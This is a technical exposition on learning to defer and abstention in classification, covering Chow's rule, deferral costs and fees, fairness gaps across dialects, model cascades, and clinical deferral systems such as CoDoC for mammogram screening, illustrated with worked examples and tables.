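Most experimenters don't know the expert's true accuracy at each input, so they can't apply the rule directly. Mozannar and Sontag avoided this problem in 2020 by simulating the experts. They used 24,783 tweets that human annotators had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They used an existing language model to estimate the probability that each tweet was in African-American English (AAE), and counted a tweet as AAE if that probability was above one half.

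The first simulated expert was right on 90% of AAE tweets and 90% of the others. The second was right on 75% of AAE tweets and 90% of the others, and the third was right on 90% of AAE tweets and 75% of the others.

The experiment compared three ways of deciding when to defer:

- The oracle used a classifier trained in the ordinary way and applied Proposition 2 with the expert's true accuracy. With the second expert, it deferred an AAE tweet if the classifier's highest probability was at most 0.75, and any other tweet if it was at most 0.90.
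- The learned system was a single network, trained with Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss to label tweets and to defer. Nobody told it the expert's accuracy.
- The confidence method trained one network to label tweets and another to predict whether the expert would be right, then went with whichever was more confident.

The oracle is not quite the optimal rule, because its posterior is still a network's estimate. Only its knowledge of the expert is exact.

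With the second expert, who is less accurate on AAE tweets, system accuracy was 93.22% for the oracle, 92.91% for the learned system and 92.42% for the confidence method. The classifier alone scored 88.26% and the expert alone 84.28%, so all three systems were at least four points better than either. The classifier was right on 94.49% of the tweets that the oracle left to it, because these were mainly the easy ones.

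The oracle also came first with the other two experts, but it never led the other methods by more than 0.8 points. Knowing the expert's exact accuracy therefore helped little here. This is less surprising because each expert's accuracy took at most two values, depending only on dialect. Real experts are harder to model, and the gain from deferring can disappear, as it did on Sun and colleagues' smallest dataset.

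### Why the gap between dialects can grow

Mozannar and Sontag also measured how evenly the systems treated AAE tweets and other tweets, using the gap between the false-positive rates for the two groups. A false positive here is a harmless tweet that the system labels as hateful or offensive. For the classifier alone, the gap was 22.6 percentage points.

| Simulated expert | Expert alone | Oracle | Learned system | Confidence method |
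|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate on both | 0.031 | 0.32 | 0.294 | 0.45 |
| Less accurate on AAE | 0.071 | 0.449 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Less accurate on other tweets | 0.084 | 0.15 | 0.231 | 0.15 |

The first row is surprising because the expert treats the two groups almost equally, yet all three systems have a wider gap than the classifier alone. The confidence method roughly doubles the gap. In the last row, the expert's own gap is the largest of the three, but the oracle and the confidence method narrow the system's gap to 0.15.

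Bad training can't be the whole explanation, because the oracle also widens the gap. An invented example shows how the exact rule can do this. Suppose 100 tweets in dialect A all look alike to the model, but 95 are offensive and 5 are harmless. Another 100 tweets in dialect B also look alike to it, but 60 are offensive and 40 are harmless. The expert is right on 90% of tweets of every kind.

The best label for both groups is "offensive", which is wrong 5% of the time for dialect A and 40% for dialect B. The expert is wrong 10% of the time for each dialect, so the system should answer for dialect A and defer to the expert for dialect B.

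| Policy | Expected errors in 200 tweets | False-positive rate, A | False-positive rate, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier answers everything | 45 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Expert answers everything | 20 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Optimal rule | 15 | 100% | 10% | 0.90 |

Neither the classifier nor the expert has any gap, but the system that makes the fewest errors has a gap of 90 points, because the expected cost and the false-positive rate average over different tweets. The expected cost at $x$ counts every tweet that looks like $x$, and in dialect A the 5 harmless ones have little weight beside the 95 offensive ones. The false-positive rate for dialect A counts only the harmless tweets, and the system flags all of them. The average cost does not penalise the system for concentrating its mistakes on those tweets.

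Deferral can also make a system fairer, as the last row of the experiment shows. Madras and colleagues reported in 2018 that deferral could improve both the accuracy and the fairness of a whole system, in simulations where decision-makers were inconsistent, were biased or had side information. This is consistent with the hate-speech result, because when only average error counts, the gap can widen or narrow depending on which inputs the system defers.

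Keeping the gap small requires an explicit constraint, which may reduce accuracy. In the invented example, sending dialect A to the expert as well would close the gap but add five errors. Mozannar and Sontag expect such constraints to be easier to add when the classifier can adapt during training. A limit on the gap also makes the decisions on different tweets depend on each other, much as a limit on referrals does.

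## A constant charge for not answering: Chow's abstention rule

With one expert and no fees, the cutoff for answering was the expert's accuracy, which can change from one film to the next. In abstention, the cutoff is fixed because declining to answer has the same cost $c$ on every input. There are then $n+1$ options, the $n$ labels and declining, and choosing label $y$ has expected cost $1 - \eta_y(x)$.

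The cheapest label is the most probable one, so under the top-1 rule the system answers when

$$1 - \max_y \eta_y(x) \leq c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \max_y \eta_y(x) \geq 1 - c,$$

and declines otherwise. This is Chow's rule. With $c = 0.2$, the system answers when its best label has a posterior of at least 0.8. On the original chest film, "no pneumonia" has a posterior of 0.70. Answering would cost 0.30 on average, so the system declines. On the clearer film, where the posterior is 0.90, answering costs only 0.10, so the system answers.

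The rule doesn't require the full posterior, as Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. If $c = 0.2$, the system answers "pneumonia" whether the posterior for pneumonia is 0.88 or 0.96. They therefore train one yes-or-no classifier per label to predict whether that label's posterior exceeds $1 - c$. When $c$ is below one half, at most one label can pass this test, because two posteriors can't both exceed one half. If no label passes, the system declines to answer.

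Chow's rule never abstains if the charge $c$ is higher than $1 - 1/n$, as *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (2015) notes. This limit is 0.5 for two labels and 0.9 for ten. The $n$ posteriors add up to 1, so the largest is at least $1/n$, and the most probable label is wrong with probability at most $1 - 1/n$. Answering with that label therefore has a lower expected loss than abstaining.

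Most papers nonetheless assume that $c$ is below 0.5, even with many labels. This ensures that the system never gives an answer that is more likely to be wrong than right. With ten labels and $c = 0.6$, it would answer with a label whose posterior was only 0.40.

The same argument works for a classifier we can't retrain. In *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, Soen (2025) states Chow's rule for any fixed model and any loss: decline when the model's expected loss at $x$ is at least $c$. Suppose $c = 0.4$ and a vendor's classifier answers "pneumonia" on our film. That answer has an expected loss of 0.70, so the system should decline. If the classifier had answered "no pneumonia", the expected loss would have been 0.30, and the system should have given that answer.

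### Which cost has to be zero

Deferral includes abstention as a special case, but the literature is inconsistent about the conditions that produce it. In *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil and colleagues write that the optimal rule becomes Chow's "when consultation costs are zero", but just below their lemma on the optimal rule, they instead set the experts' error weight to zero. These conditions are different because they use "consultation cost" to mean the fee $\beta_j$.

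The table covers the case of one expert, where labels have an error weight of 1 and no fee. The system answers when the largest posterior is at least 1 minus the expected loss from deferring.

| Expert's error weight | Expert's fee | Expert's accuracy | Expected cost of deferring | Lowest posterior for answering | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Varies with $x$ | $1 - P(M = Y \mid x)$ | $P(M = Y \mid x)$ | Comparison with the expert |
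| 0 | $c$ | Any | $c$ | $1 - c$ | Chow's rule |
| 0 | 0 | Any | 0 | 1 | Always defer |
| 1 | $c$ | Always right | $c$ | $1 - c$ | Chow's rule |
| 1 | $\beta$ | Wrong at rate $e$ on every input | $e + \beta$ | $1 - e - \beta$ | Chow's rule with $c = e + \beta$ |

With a zero fee, the system follows Chow's rule only if the expert has the same error rate $e$ on every input, in which case $c = e$. The radiologist's accuracy was 0.85 on one film and 0.60 on another, so without a fee the system deferred on the first and classified the second itself, even though the largest posterior was 0.70 on both. Chow's rule treats the two films alike for every value of $c$.

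Setting the expert's error weight to zero works as long as the fee stays positive. Each deferral then adds $c$ to the loss whether or not the expert is right, so the expert's accuracy has no effect on the decision. If the fee is also zero, deferring adds no loss. The system would then defer on every film whose label is at all uncertain, and on the remaining films deferring and predicting would have the same expected loss. Taken literally, the paper's two conditions together therefore give a system that always defers. The correct condition is an error weight of zero and a fee of $c$.

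With an error weight of zero, the system isn't charged for the expert's mistakes, even if the expert makes many. A perfect expert leads to the same rule because it makes no mistakes. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, obtain Chow's rule by assuming a perfect expert. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, obtain abstention by removing the expert's loss and keeping the charge for each deferral.

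Soen and colleagues also use "Chow's rule" more broadly, for deferring whenever the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least $c$. This broader rule gives a fixed threshold only in special cases.

Mozannar and Sontag avoid the ambiguity by requiring the total loss from deferring to equal a constant $c > 0$, whatever combination of fee and mistakes produces it.

Mozannar and Sontag also compare learning to defer with learning to abstain when data is limited. For two labels, they bound how much worse a classifier and rejector fitted to a sample can be than the best available pair. Some terms in the bound depend on how often the expert errs. If the expert never errs, the bound reduces to an earlier one for abstention with $c = 0$, which is not a useful form of abstention because the optimal rule is to defer everything. Mozannar and Sontag take the extra terms that depend on the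 expert's errors as evidence that learning to defer requires more data than learning to abstain.

### When a fixed threshold is optimal

With several experts, only the cheapest one at each input matters for the decision to answer. Write its expected cost as

$$D(x) = \min_{j > n} C_j(x).$$

The system should answer when $\max_y \eta_y(x) \geq 1 - D(x)$. If $D(x) = c$ for every input, this is Chow's rule, and a fixed threshold of $1 - c$ is optimal.

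Each expert's expected cost may still vary between inputs. Suppose one radiologist has an expected cost of 0.20 on adults' films and 0.40 on children's, and a second has the reverse. The lower of the two expected costs is always 0.20, so the system should answer whenever its best label has a posterior probability of at least 0.8. When it defers, it needs the patient's age to choose between the radiologists.

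If $D(x)$ varies, deferral is abstention with a charge that varies with the input. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, write Chow's rule with a charge $c(x)$ in place of $c$. They also derive a version for predicting a number instead of a label. Under squared error, the best prediction is the mean of the right answer given $x$, and the system should abstain if the variance of the right answer given $x$ exceeds $c(x)$.

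The practical difference is that the system's designer sets the charge in abstention, whereas in deferral someone has to estimate it from the experts' past answers.

Ignoring the variation can increase errors. Suppose the two films with a posterior of 0.70 are equally common and the radiologist charges no fee. A rule with a fixed threshold either answers both, with an average error rate of 0.30, or defers both, with an average error rate of $(0.15 + 0.40)/2 = 0.275$. The optimal rule defers only on the film that the radiologist reads well, which lowers the average error rate to $(0.15 + 0.30)/2 = 0.225$.

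### Passing hard questions to a larger model

Fixed thresholds are common in cascades, where a small model answers first and a larger one, which needs more compute, takes over if the small model's confidence is low. Confidence is usually the highest probability that the small model assigns to any label. Jitkrittum and colleagues set out to explain why this method often works well even though it doesn't consider how well the larger model would do on the same input.

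Let $a_1(x)$ and $a_2(x)$ be the probabilities that the small and the large model are right at $x$, and let $c$ be the fee for using the large one. The optimal rule defers when

$$a_2(x) - a_1(x) > c.$$

If the confidence is accurate, a confidence threshold defers when $a_1(x)$ is low. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the two methods achieve the same accuracy at every rate of deferral if $a_1(x)$ and $a_1(x) - a_2(x)$ rank the inputs in the same order. This condition means that the larger model helps most where the small one is least confident.

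This holds if the larger model is equally accurate on every input, but it can also hold when the model's accuracy varies. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Small model's accuracy | Generalist's accuracy | Gain from generalist | Specialist's accuracy | Gain from specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
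| Easy | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The generalist's accuracy varies, but its gain shrinks steadily as the small model's confidence rises. With a fee of 0.10, the system should defer on hard and medium questions, and a threshold of 0.8 does exactly this. A constant expected cost of deferring is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a fixed threshold to be optimal.

With the specialist, the system should defer only on medium questions. No confidence threshold can do this, because any threshold that sends the medium questions to the specialist also sends the hard ones.

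Jitkrittum and colleagues tested this case in 2023 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The small model had trained on every class. The larger one had trained on all the dog images, which cover 119 classes, and on a varying fraction of the rest. When that fraction was 100%, both models were generalists, and a rule that compared their confidences did little better than one that used only the small model's confidence. When the fraction fell to 4% or 2%, the rule that compared confidences was significantly more accurate, because it deferred mainly dog images to the larger model.

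Comparing confidences means running the larger model on every input, which defeats the purpose of a cascade. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore also trained a small network to predict the gain from deferring, using only the first model's output probabilities. They tried this on three problems:

- With a dog specialist, the network improved accuracy, especially when the system deferred few images.
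- With random labels on some classes, confidence alone wasted deferrals on images that neither model could get right. The network learned to leave those images with the small model.
- When some classes were rare in training but common in testing, the larger model coped better with the rare classes, and the network learned to send it those images.

On ordinary data, the network offered little or no gain. If the larger model's probabilities match the true posterior, its chance of being right is the largest posterior probability, which the small model already estimates. Even with only two small hidden layers, the network could also overfit. It did so when the larger model had trained on 8% of the non-dog images, which made the gain from deferring harder to predict.

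Soen and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 on altered versions of CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, and on medical images. All the methods performed similarly on clean data. The confidence-based method did extremely badly on a set of skin images where the expert was a specialist. The network that predicts the gain did well there, although its results varied a lot between runs. It failed on a set of tissue images with another specialist.

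Other recent tests use language models. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (October 2026) compared two rules for deciding when a small model should defer to the larger Gemma 4 31B, one based on the small model's top probability and the other learned. It found no difference in accuracy at any deferral rate, and the confidence intervals ruled out a gain of more than about 0.4 percentage points for the learned rule. One model was right and the other wrong on only a few prompts, so no rule could gain much and a learned rule had little to train on.

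Confidence also has to separate right answers from wrong ones. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, asked three small models to score students' work and state their confidence. Two gave confidences that varied enough to be useful, and neither of the cascades built on them did detectably worse than the large model. The third gave nearly the same confidence every time, and no threshold let its cascade match the large model.

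High accuracy doesn't guarantee informative confidence. In *System Switch* (2026), fast decision models passed their least confident decisions to a slower reasoning model. For the two most accurate fast models without training on the task, this was no better than deferring at random. Another fast model had informative confidence but was stronger than the reasoning model, so deferring by confidence beat deferring at random but never beat leaving every decision with the fast model.

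A weaker second model can still help if it does better than the first on the items the first defers. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a cascade for spotting false statements that starts with its most accurate model. For three types of error, accuracy was highest when that model deferred 20–30% of the items. For another type, every tested rate of deferral lowered accuracy.

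A threshold can also come directly from the larger model's error rate. In *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rescale the small model's confidence so that it better matches how often the model is right. The small model then answers if its confidence is at least the larger model's average accuracy. This is Chow's rule with $c = e$. Their theory adds a charge for computing, which gives $c = e + \beta$.

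Their proof assumes that the larger model's expected loss does not vary with the small model's confidence. This assumption is weaker than requiring the same loss at every input, but it will often be false because some questions are hard for both models. In the example above, the generalist's average accuracy is 0.85. With no fee, a threshold of 0.85 would leave the easy questions with the small model, which is right on 90% of them, even though the generalist is right on 95%.

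On six language benchmarks, the method avoided about 47% of calls to the larger model and improved accuracy by an average of 1.9% in relative terms over the larger model alone. Some of this gain may come from merging the two models' outputs after deferral, which the method does when tests on separate data suggest that it helps.

### A set charge and a set coverage

Choosing $c$ can be difficult, especially when mistakes and delays have no common unit. Selective classification avoids the charge by fixing how often the system must answer or how many mistakes its answers may contain. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare three versions of the problem:

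- With a set charge, the system minimises the average cost of mistakes and abstentions.
- With a set coverage, it minimises the error rate among its answers while answering at least a given share of inputs.
- With a set error rate, it answers as many inputs as possible while keeping the error rate among its answers below a limit.

They prove that all three problems have an optimal solution of the same form. The system answers with the best label if the expected loss at $x$ is below some threshold, and declines if it is above. The threshold equals the charge in the first problem, but depends on the whole distribution of inputs in the other two.

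Suppose a hospital receives four equally common kinds of film.

| Largest posterior | Charge of 0.2 | Coverage of at least 75% | Error rate of at most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| 0.85 | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| 0.75 | Decline | Answer | Decline |
| 0.60 | Decline | Decline | Decline |

In the last column, the limit on the average error is 10%, but the system still answers films with a 15% chance of error because films with a 5% chance of error bring the average down to exactly 10%. The threshold for a single film can therefore be higher than the limit on the average.

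A system that must answer a fixed share of cases may have to choose some of them at random, which is never necessary with a fixed charge for not answering. To answer exactly 60% of films, for example, the system should answer all films of the first two kinds and a random 40% of the third.

The two approaches also behave differently when the mix of films changes, because under a coverage requirement, whether the system answers a given film depends on which other films arrive. Suppose the hospital begins to receive only the two harder kinds, in equal numbers. With a charge of 0.2, the system declines them all. With a required coverage of 75%, it must answer every film of the third kind and half of the fourth, and its error rate rises to 30%.

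*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* showed that one can calculate the error rate from how the abstention rate changes with the charge. As the charge rises, the system starts to answer films whose chance of error equals the current charge. In the example, it starts to answer a quarter of all films at a charge of 0.05 and another quarter at 0.15. At a charge of 0.2, it therefore gets $0.25 \times 0.05 + 0.25 \times 0.15 = 5\%$ of all films wrong, or 10% of those it answers. This calculation requires accurate posteriors, but no labels.

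Abstaining to meet a fixed coverage requires less of the model than abstaining at a fixed charge, because only the order of its confidences matters. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) proves that a recalibration that preserves this order leaves the available combinations of error rate and coverage unchanged. Suppose an overconfident model reports 0.99, 0.97, 0.93 and 0.90 for the four kinds of film. It can still pick the best half to answer. But with a charge of 0.2, all four values exceed the threshold of 0.8, so it answers everything. This adds 0.05 to the expected cost of each film of the third kind and 0.20 to that of each film of the fourth, an average of 0.0625 across all films.

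Neither approach is safe if the errors in the posterior also change the order. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that a single threshold is not optimal in that case and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. For example, a reported confidence of 0.85 might mean a true probability of 0.90 when the answer is "no pneumonia" but only 0.75 when it is "pneumonia". With $c = 0.2$, the system should answer "no pneumonia" but withhold "pneumonia", so "pneumonia" needs a higher threshold.

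## Several experts with fees and unequal error costs

A system with several experts has to decide whom to ask as well as whether to ask, and the most accurate expert can be the wrong choice. Suppose three people at a hospital can read chest films. The fee is 0.02 for the trainee, 0.06 for the general radiologist and 0.15 for the chest specialist. A senior colleague reviews the trainee's reports the next morning, which halves the average harm from a mistake, so the trainee's error weight is 0.5. All other error weights are 1.

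| Entity | Chance of error, clear film | Expected cost, clear film | Chance of error, difficult film | Expected cost, difficult film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's best label | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Trainee | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| General radiologist | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Specialist | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The specialist makes the fewest mistakes on both films, but the rule sends the clear film to the trainee and only the difficult one to the specialist. On the clear film the trainee is no more accurate than the model, and has a lower expected cost only because the trainee's mistakes do less harm.

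*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three models. The most accurate model is also the most expensive, and the best choice again varies from input to input.

### The highest fee worth paying

Expert $j$ has the lowest expected cost at $x$ as long as its fee is no higher than

$$\beta_j^{\max}(x) = \min_{i \neq j} C_i(x) - \alpha_j\, P(M_j \neq Y \mid x).$$

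This is the cost of the best alternative minus the expected loss from the expert's own mistakes. For the specialist it is $0.26 - 0.06 = 0.20$ on the difficult film and $0.12 - 0.04 = 0.08$ on the clear one. A fee of 0.15 lies between the two, so the rule sends the specialist only the difficult film.

The gap between this limit and the actual fee is the saving from having the expert available. On the difficult film, the specialist saves 0.05. If half of all films are difficult, the average saving is 0.025 per film. The hospital should pay at most that much per film, on top of the fees, to keep the specialist on call.

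The limit depends on who else is available. If both colleagues were away, the specialist's limit on the difficult film would rise to $0.40 - 0.06 = 0.34$.

It can also be negative. For the trainee on the difficult film it is $0.21 - 0.25 = -0.04$, so the system shouldn't ask the trainee even for free. A designer who wants more deferral can add a bonus for deferring, which acts as a negative fee. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) did this for antibiotic prescriptions by adding "defer" to the list of treatments and giving it the reward of the doctor's actual choice plus a bonus of up to 0.10. Once the system deferred more than 40% of cases, its advantage over the doctors on the remaining cases grew, because it kept the cases on which doctors did worst.

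### Redundant experts and copies

The general radiologist's limit is 0.04 on the clear film and 0.01 on the difficult one. The fee of 0.06 is above both, so if these are the only kinds of film, the rule never chooses the general radiologist. The hospital could drop this expert without raising its average cost.

Neither colleague makes the general radiologist redundant alone. The trainee costs more on the difficult film and the specialist costs more on the clear one. For expert $i$ to make expert $j$ redundant single-handedly, $C_i(x) \leq C_j(x)$ has to hold at every input. If both have an error weight of 1, this means

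$$\beta_j - \beta_i \;\geq\; P(M_j = Y \mid x) - P(M_i = Y \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

For expert $j$ to be redundant, the extra fee for $j$ must be at least as large as $j$'s biggest accuracy advantage on any input. An expert who charges the same fee but is less accurate on average is therefore not necessarily redundant.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that if one expert has a lower expected cost than the model and every other expert on every case, the optimal rule would send all cases to that expert, which is rarely feasible.

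Redundancy holds only at the current fees. If the general radiologist's fee fell to 0.03, the rule would choose this expert on clear films.

An exact copy of an expert is redundant. If A has an expected cost of 0.30 in the earlier five-entity example, adding a second A leaves the minimum at 0.30. A copy with a higher fee is never the best choice, and a copy with a lower fee replaces the original.

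Two radiologists with the same expected cost at every input count as duplicates, even if they often disagree. Duplicates can do harm in training, but the harm comes from how a network learns the rule.

### A cost for each kind of mistake

With a single error weight, an expert's misses can't count more heavily than false alarms. Alves and colleagues criticise earlier work on learning to defer for ignoring such differences between errors. To account for these differences, let $L(y, a)$ be the loss when the true label is $y$ and the answer is $a$, with $L(y, y) = 0$. A single error weight is the special case in which $L(y, a) = \alpha$ for every wrong answer.

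The cost of choosing entity $j$ is now $L(y, a_j) + \beta_j$, where $a_j$ is the label itself or the expert's answer. The proof of the top-1 rule still holds because it doesn't depend on the form of the cost. Mao and colleagues likewise assume only that costs are bounded. The loss may also depend on the input, as in fraud detection, where missing a large fraudulent payment costs more than missing a small one.

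What changes is the information needed to calculate the averages. For a label $a$ without a fee and an expert $j$, they are

$$C_a(x) = \sum_y \eta_y(x)\, L(y, a), \qquad C_j(x) = \beta_j + \sum_{y}\sum_{a} P(Y = y, M_j = a \mid x)\, L(y, a).$$

The posterior is still enough to evaluate the labels. To evaluate an expert, the formula now uses the joint distribution of the true label and the expert's answer, which gives the probability of each combination. The expert's accuracy is no longer enough because it doesn't distinguish one wrong answer from another.

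Knowing how often the expert gives each answer isn't enough either. Suppose 8% of patients like this one are ill and the expert answers "disease" for 8% of them. Those 8% could be exactly the ill patients, or they could all be healthy. If a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, the expected loss is 0 in the first case and $0.08 \times 10 + 0.08 \times 1 = 0.88$ in the second.

With ten labels, each expert can make 90 kinds of mistake. A system with fixed losses can avoid estimating all 90 probabilities by predicting the expert's average loss directly from past cases. But if the hospital later changes the losses, it has to refit the predictor, whereas with the joint distribution it only has to redo the sum with the new losses.

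### Two readers with the same accuracy

Suppose that in a screening test the posterior probability of disease is 0.08, a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1. Two readers each charge 0.35 and are right 95% of the time. The lenient reader's errors are all misses, and the strict reader's are all false alarms.

| Entity | Chance of a miss | Chance of a false alarm | Expected loss from mistakes | Fee | Expected cost |
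|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "healthy" | 0.08 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Answer "disease" | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Lenient reader | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Strict reader | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Under the rule, the system defers to the strict reader. If only the lenient reader were available, the system should answer "healthy" itself, because that has an expected cost of 0.80, compared with 0.85 for deferring. A single error weight cannot reproduce this result, because it would give both readers the same expected cost.

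Of every 100 patients like this one, 8 are ill. The lenient reader finds 3 of them. The strict reader finds all 8 and wrongly flags 5 of the 92 healthy patients. If only one reader were available, the highest fee worth paying would be 0.30 for the lenient reader and 0.75 for the strict one.

The unequal losses also change which label the model should output. "Healthy" has the lower expected loss only when the probability of disease is below 1/11, or about 9%. At 10%, "disease" is the better label, even though the patient is nine times as likely to be healthy.

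The next table varies the cost of a miss and keeps everything else the same.

| Cost of a miss | "Healthy" | "Disease" | Lenient reader | Strict reader | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.40 | "Healthy" |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 | "Healthy" or strict reader |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.40 | Strict reader |
| 20 | 1.60 | 0.92 | 1.35 | 0.40 | Strict reader |

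Above 5, the exact cost of a miss doesn't affect the choice. Near 5, misjudging that cost can change the choice, but a small error adds little to the total cost. A hospital that assumes 4 when the true cost is 6 will answer "healthy" at a cost of 0.48, when the better choice would have cost 0.40. If the true cost is 20, the same decision costs 1.60 instead of 0.40.

The lenient reader isn't worth a fee of 0.35 at any cost of a miss, even when the strict reader is unavailable. If a miss costs little, the reader can prevent little loss, and if it costs a lot, the system can avoid misses without paying a fee by answering "disease". The reader is most useful when a miss costs 11.5. At that point both labels cost 0.92 and the reader's mistakes cost 0.575, so the highest fee worth paying is 0.345.

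### CoDoC and clinicians' recorded decisions

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) made this kind of comparison with real clinicians' decisions. Its system, CoDoC, decides whether to use a diagnostic AI's answer or defer to the usual clinical process. *Nature Medicine* published a version in 2023. CoDoC used human readings of real medical images before Sun and colleagues' 2026 work, which they describe as the first to test learning to defer on such data.

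CoDoC leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and uses only its confidence score for each image. To train CoDoC, a hospital needs the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for a set of past cases. CoDoC uses these to estimate the advantage of deferring at each score. A parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between sensitivity, the share of ill patients the system flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. The method applies the lowest-expected-cost rule, using the AI's score in place of the full input.

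The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Of these women, 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two readers interpret each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. The table converts the reported sensitivities and specificities into counts per 100,000 women, with the same share of cancers as in the test. CoDoC appears twice, with one setting that favours sensitivity and one that favours specificity.

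| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cancers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 562 | 6,002 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 519 | 3,838 |
| CoDoC, favouring sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% | 464 | 4,822 |
| CoDoC, favouring specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% | 508 | 3,050 |

The setting that favours specificity produces fewer missed cancers and fewer false positives than double reading, so it is better however the two errors are weighted. The reduction in missed cancers is small, though, and Dvijotham and colleagues claim only that sensitivity was no worse. They report 25% fewer false positives, although the rounded rates imply about 20%. Human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case.

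Choosing between CoDoC's two settings requires deciding how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. The sensitive setting finds 44 more cancers but raises about 1,770 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed cancer is more than about 40 times as bad as a false alarm. That figure is rough because the difference in sensitivity comes from about 11 women in the test set.

On US mammograms from another hospital, read by a single radiologist, CoDoC raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% at the same sensitivity and cut human readings by 53%. It had only 26 cancers to learn from there. When a disease is rare, there can be little data on misses, so CoDoC smooths its estimates. On this small dataset, smoothing worked better than searching directly for the best thresholds.

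The results for tuberculosis were less favourable. On chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial AI systems but not the two most accurate. Even when Dvijotham and colleagues let it defer on up to ten separate ranges of scores and train on the test data, it hardly improved those two. So no rule based on the score alone would help them much, but a rule that used the image might still find cases on which the radiologists do better.

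All these tests replayed past decisions, and Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical setting "hypothetical". In practice, readers might behave differently if they knew the AI had passed them a case.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) later applied the idea to CT scans for liver fibrosis, which has five stages, in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*. They deferred 36 of the 192 patients in their internal test to a radiologist. For 23 of them, the result matched the true stage or came closer to it. The combination scored slightly higher (0.92) than the radiologists (0.91) or the model (0.90) on an index of how well the stages were told apart.

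Larger studies have tested different ways of dividing the work. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* reports that an evaluation of Google's software in the UK health service covered 175,000 women and used the AI as a second reader and to settle disagreements. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) describes MASAI, a randomised trial of AI triage in 105,915 women. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* notes that MASAI found more cancers without lowering specificity and cut radiologists' workload by 44%. These results support sharing the work with an AI, but neither study tested CoDoC's rule for when to defer.

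### Who sets the costs

Dvijotham and colleagues leave the choice of setting to the health system, since one screening centre may care most about finding cancers and another about avoiding unnecessary recalls. But a centre can set a price for a missed cancer without noticing. Suppose it maximises $\lambda$ times sensitivity plus $1 - \lambda$ times specificity, and a share $\pi$ of patients are ill. This is equivalent to minimising expected cost when

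$$\frac{\text{cost of a miss}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}} = \frac{\lambda}{1 - \lambda} \cdot \frac{1 - \pi}{\pi}.$$

In the English test, where 1.6% of women had cancer, equal weights would make one miss count as much as 61 false alarms. If the disease were half as common, the same weights would roughly double that ratio.

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, show how much can depend on such a choice. Using 114,229 past mammograms, they simulated an AI that rules out low-risk mammograms so that no radiologist reads them. They call one threshold, which gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, mathematically optimal. With cancer in 0.76% of cases, it is optimal only if missing a cancer is as bad as sending about 131 healthy women's mammograms to a radiologist.

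| Threshold on the AI's risk score | Mammograms ruled out | Ruled-out cancers that radiologists had caught | False recalls avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 41,127 (36%) | 30 | 2,444 |
| 0.20 (equal weights) | 85,220 (75%) | 141 | 5,803 |

Moving from the lower threshold to the higher one avoids 44,093 readings and 3,359 false recalls but misses 111 more cancers. For each additional cancer missed, it avoids about 400 readings and 30 false recalls. A hospital that prefers the higher threshold implicitly accepts this tradeoff.

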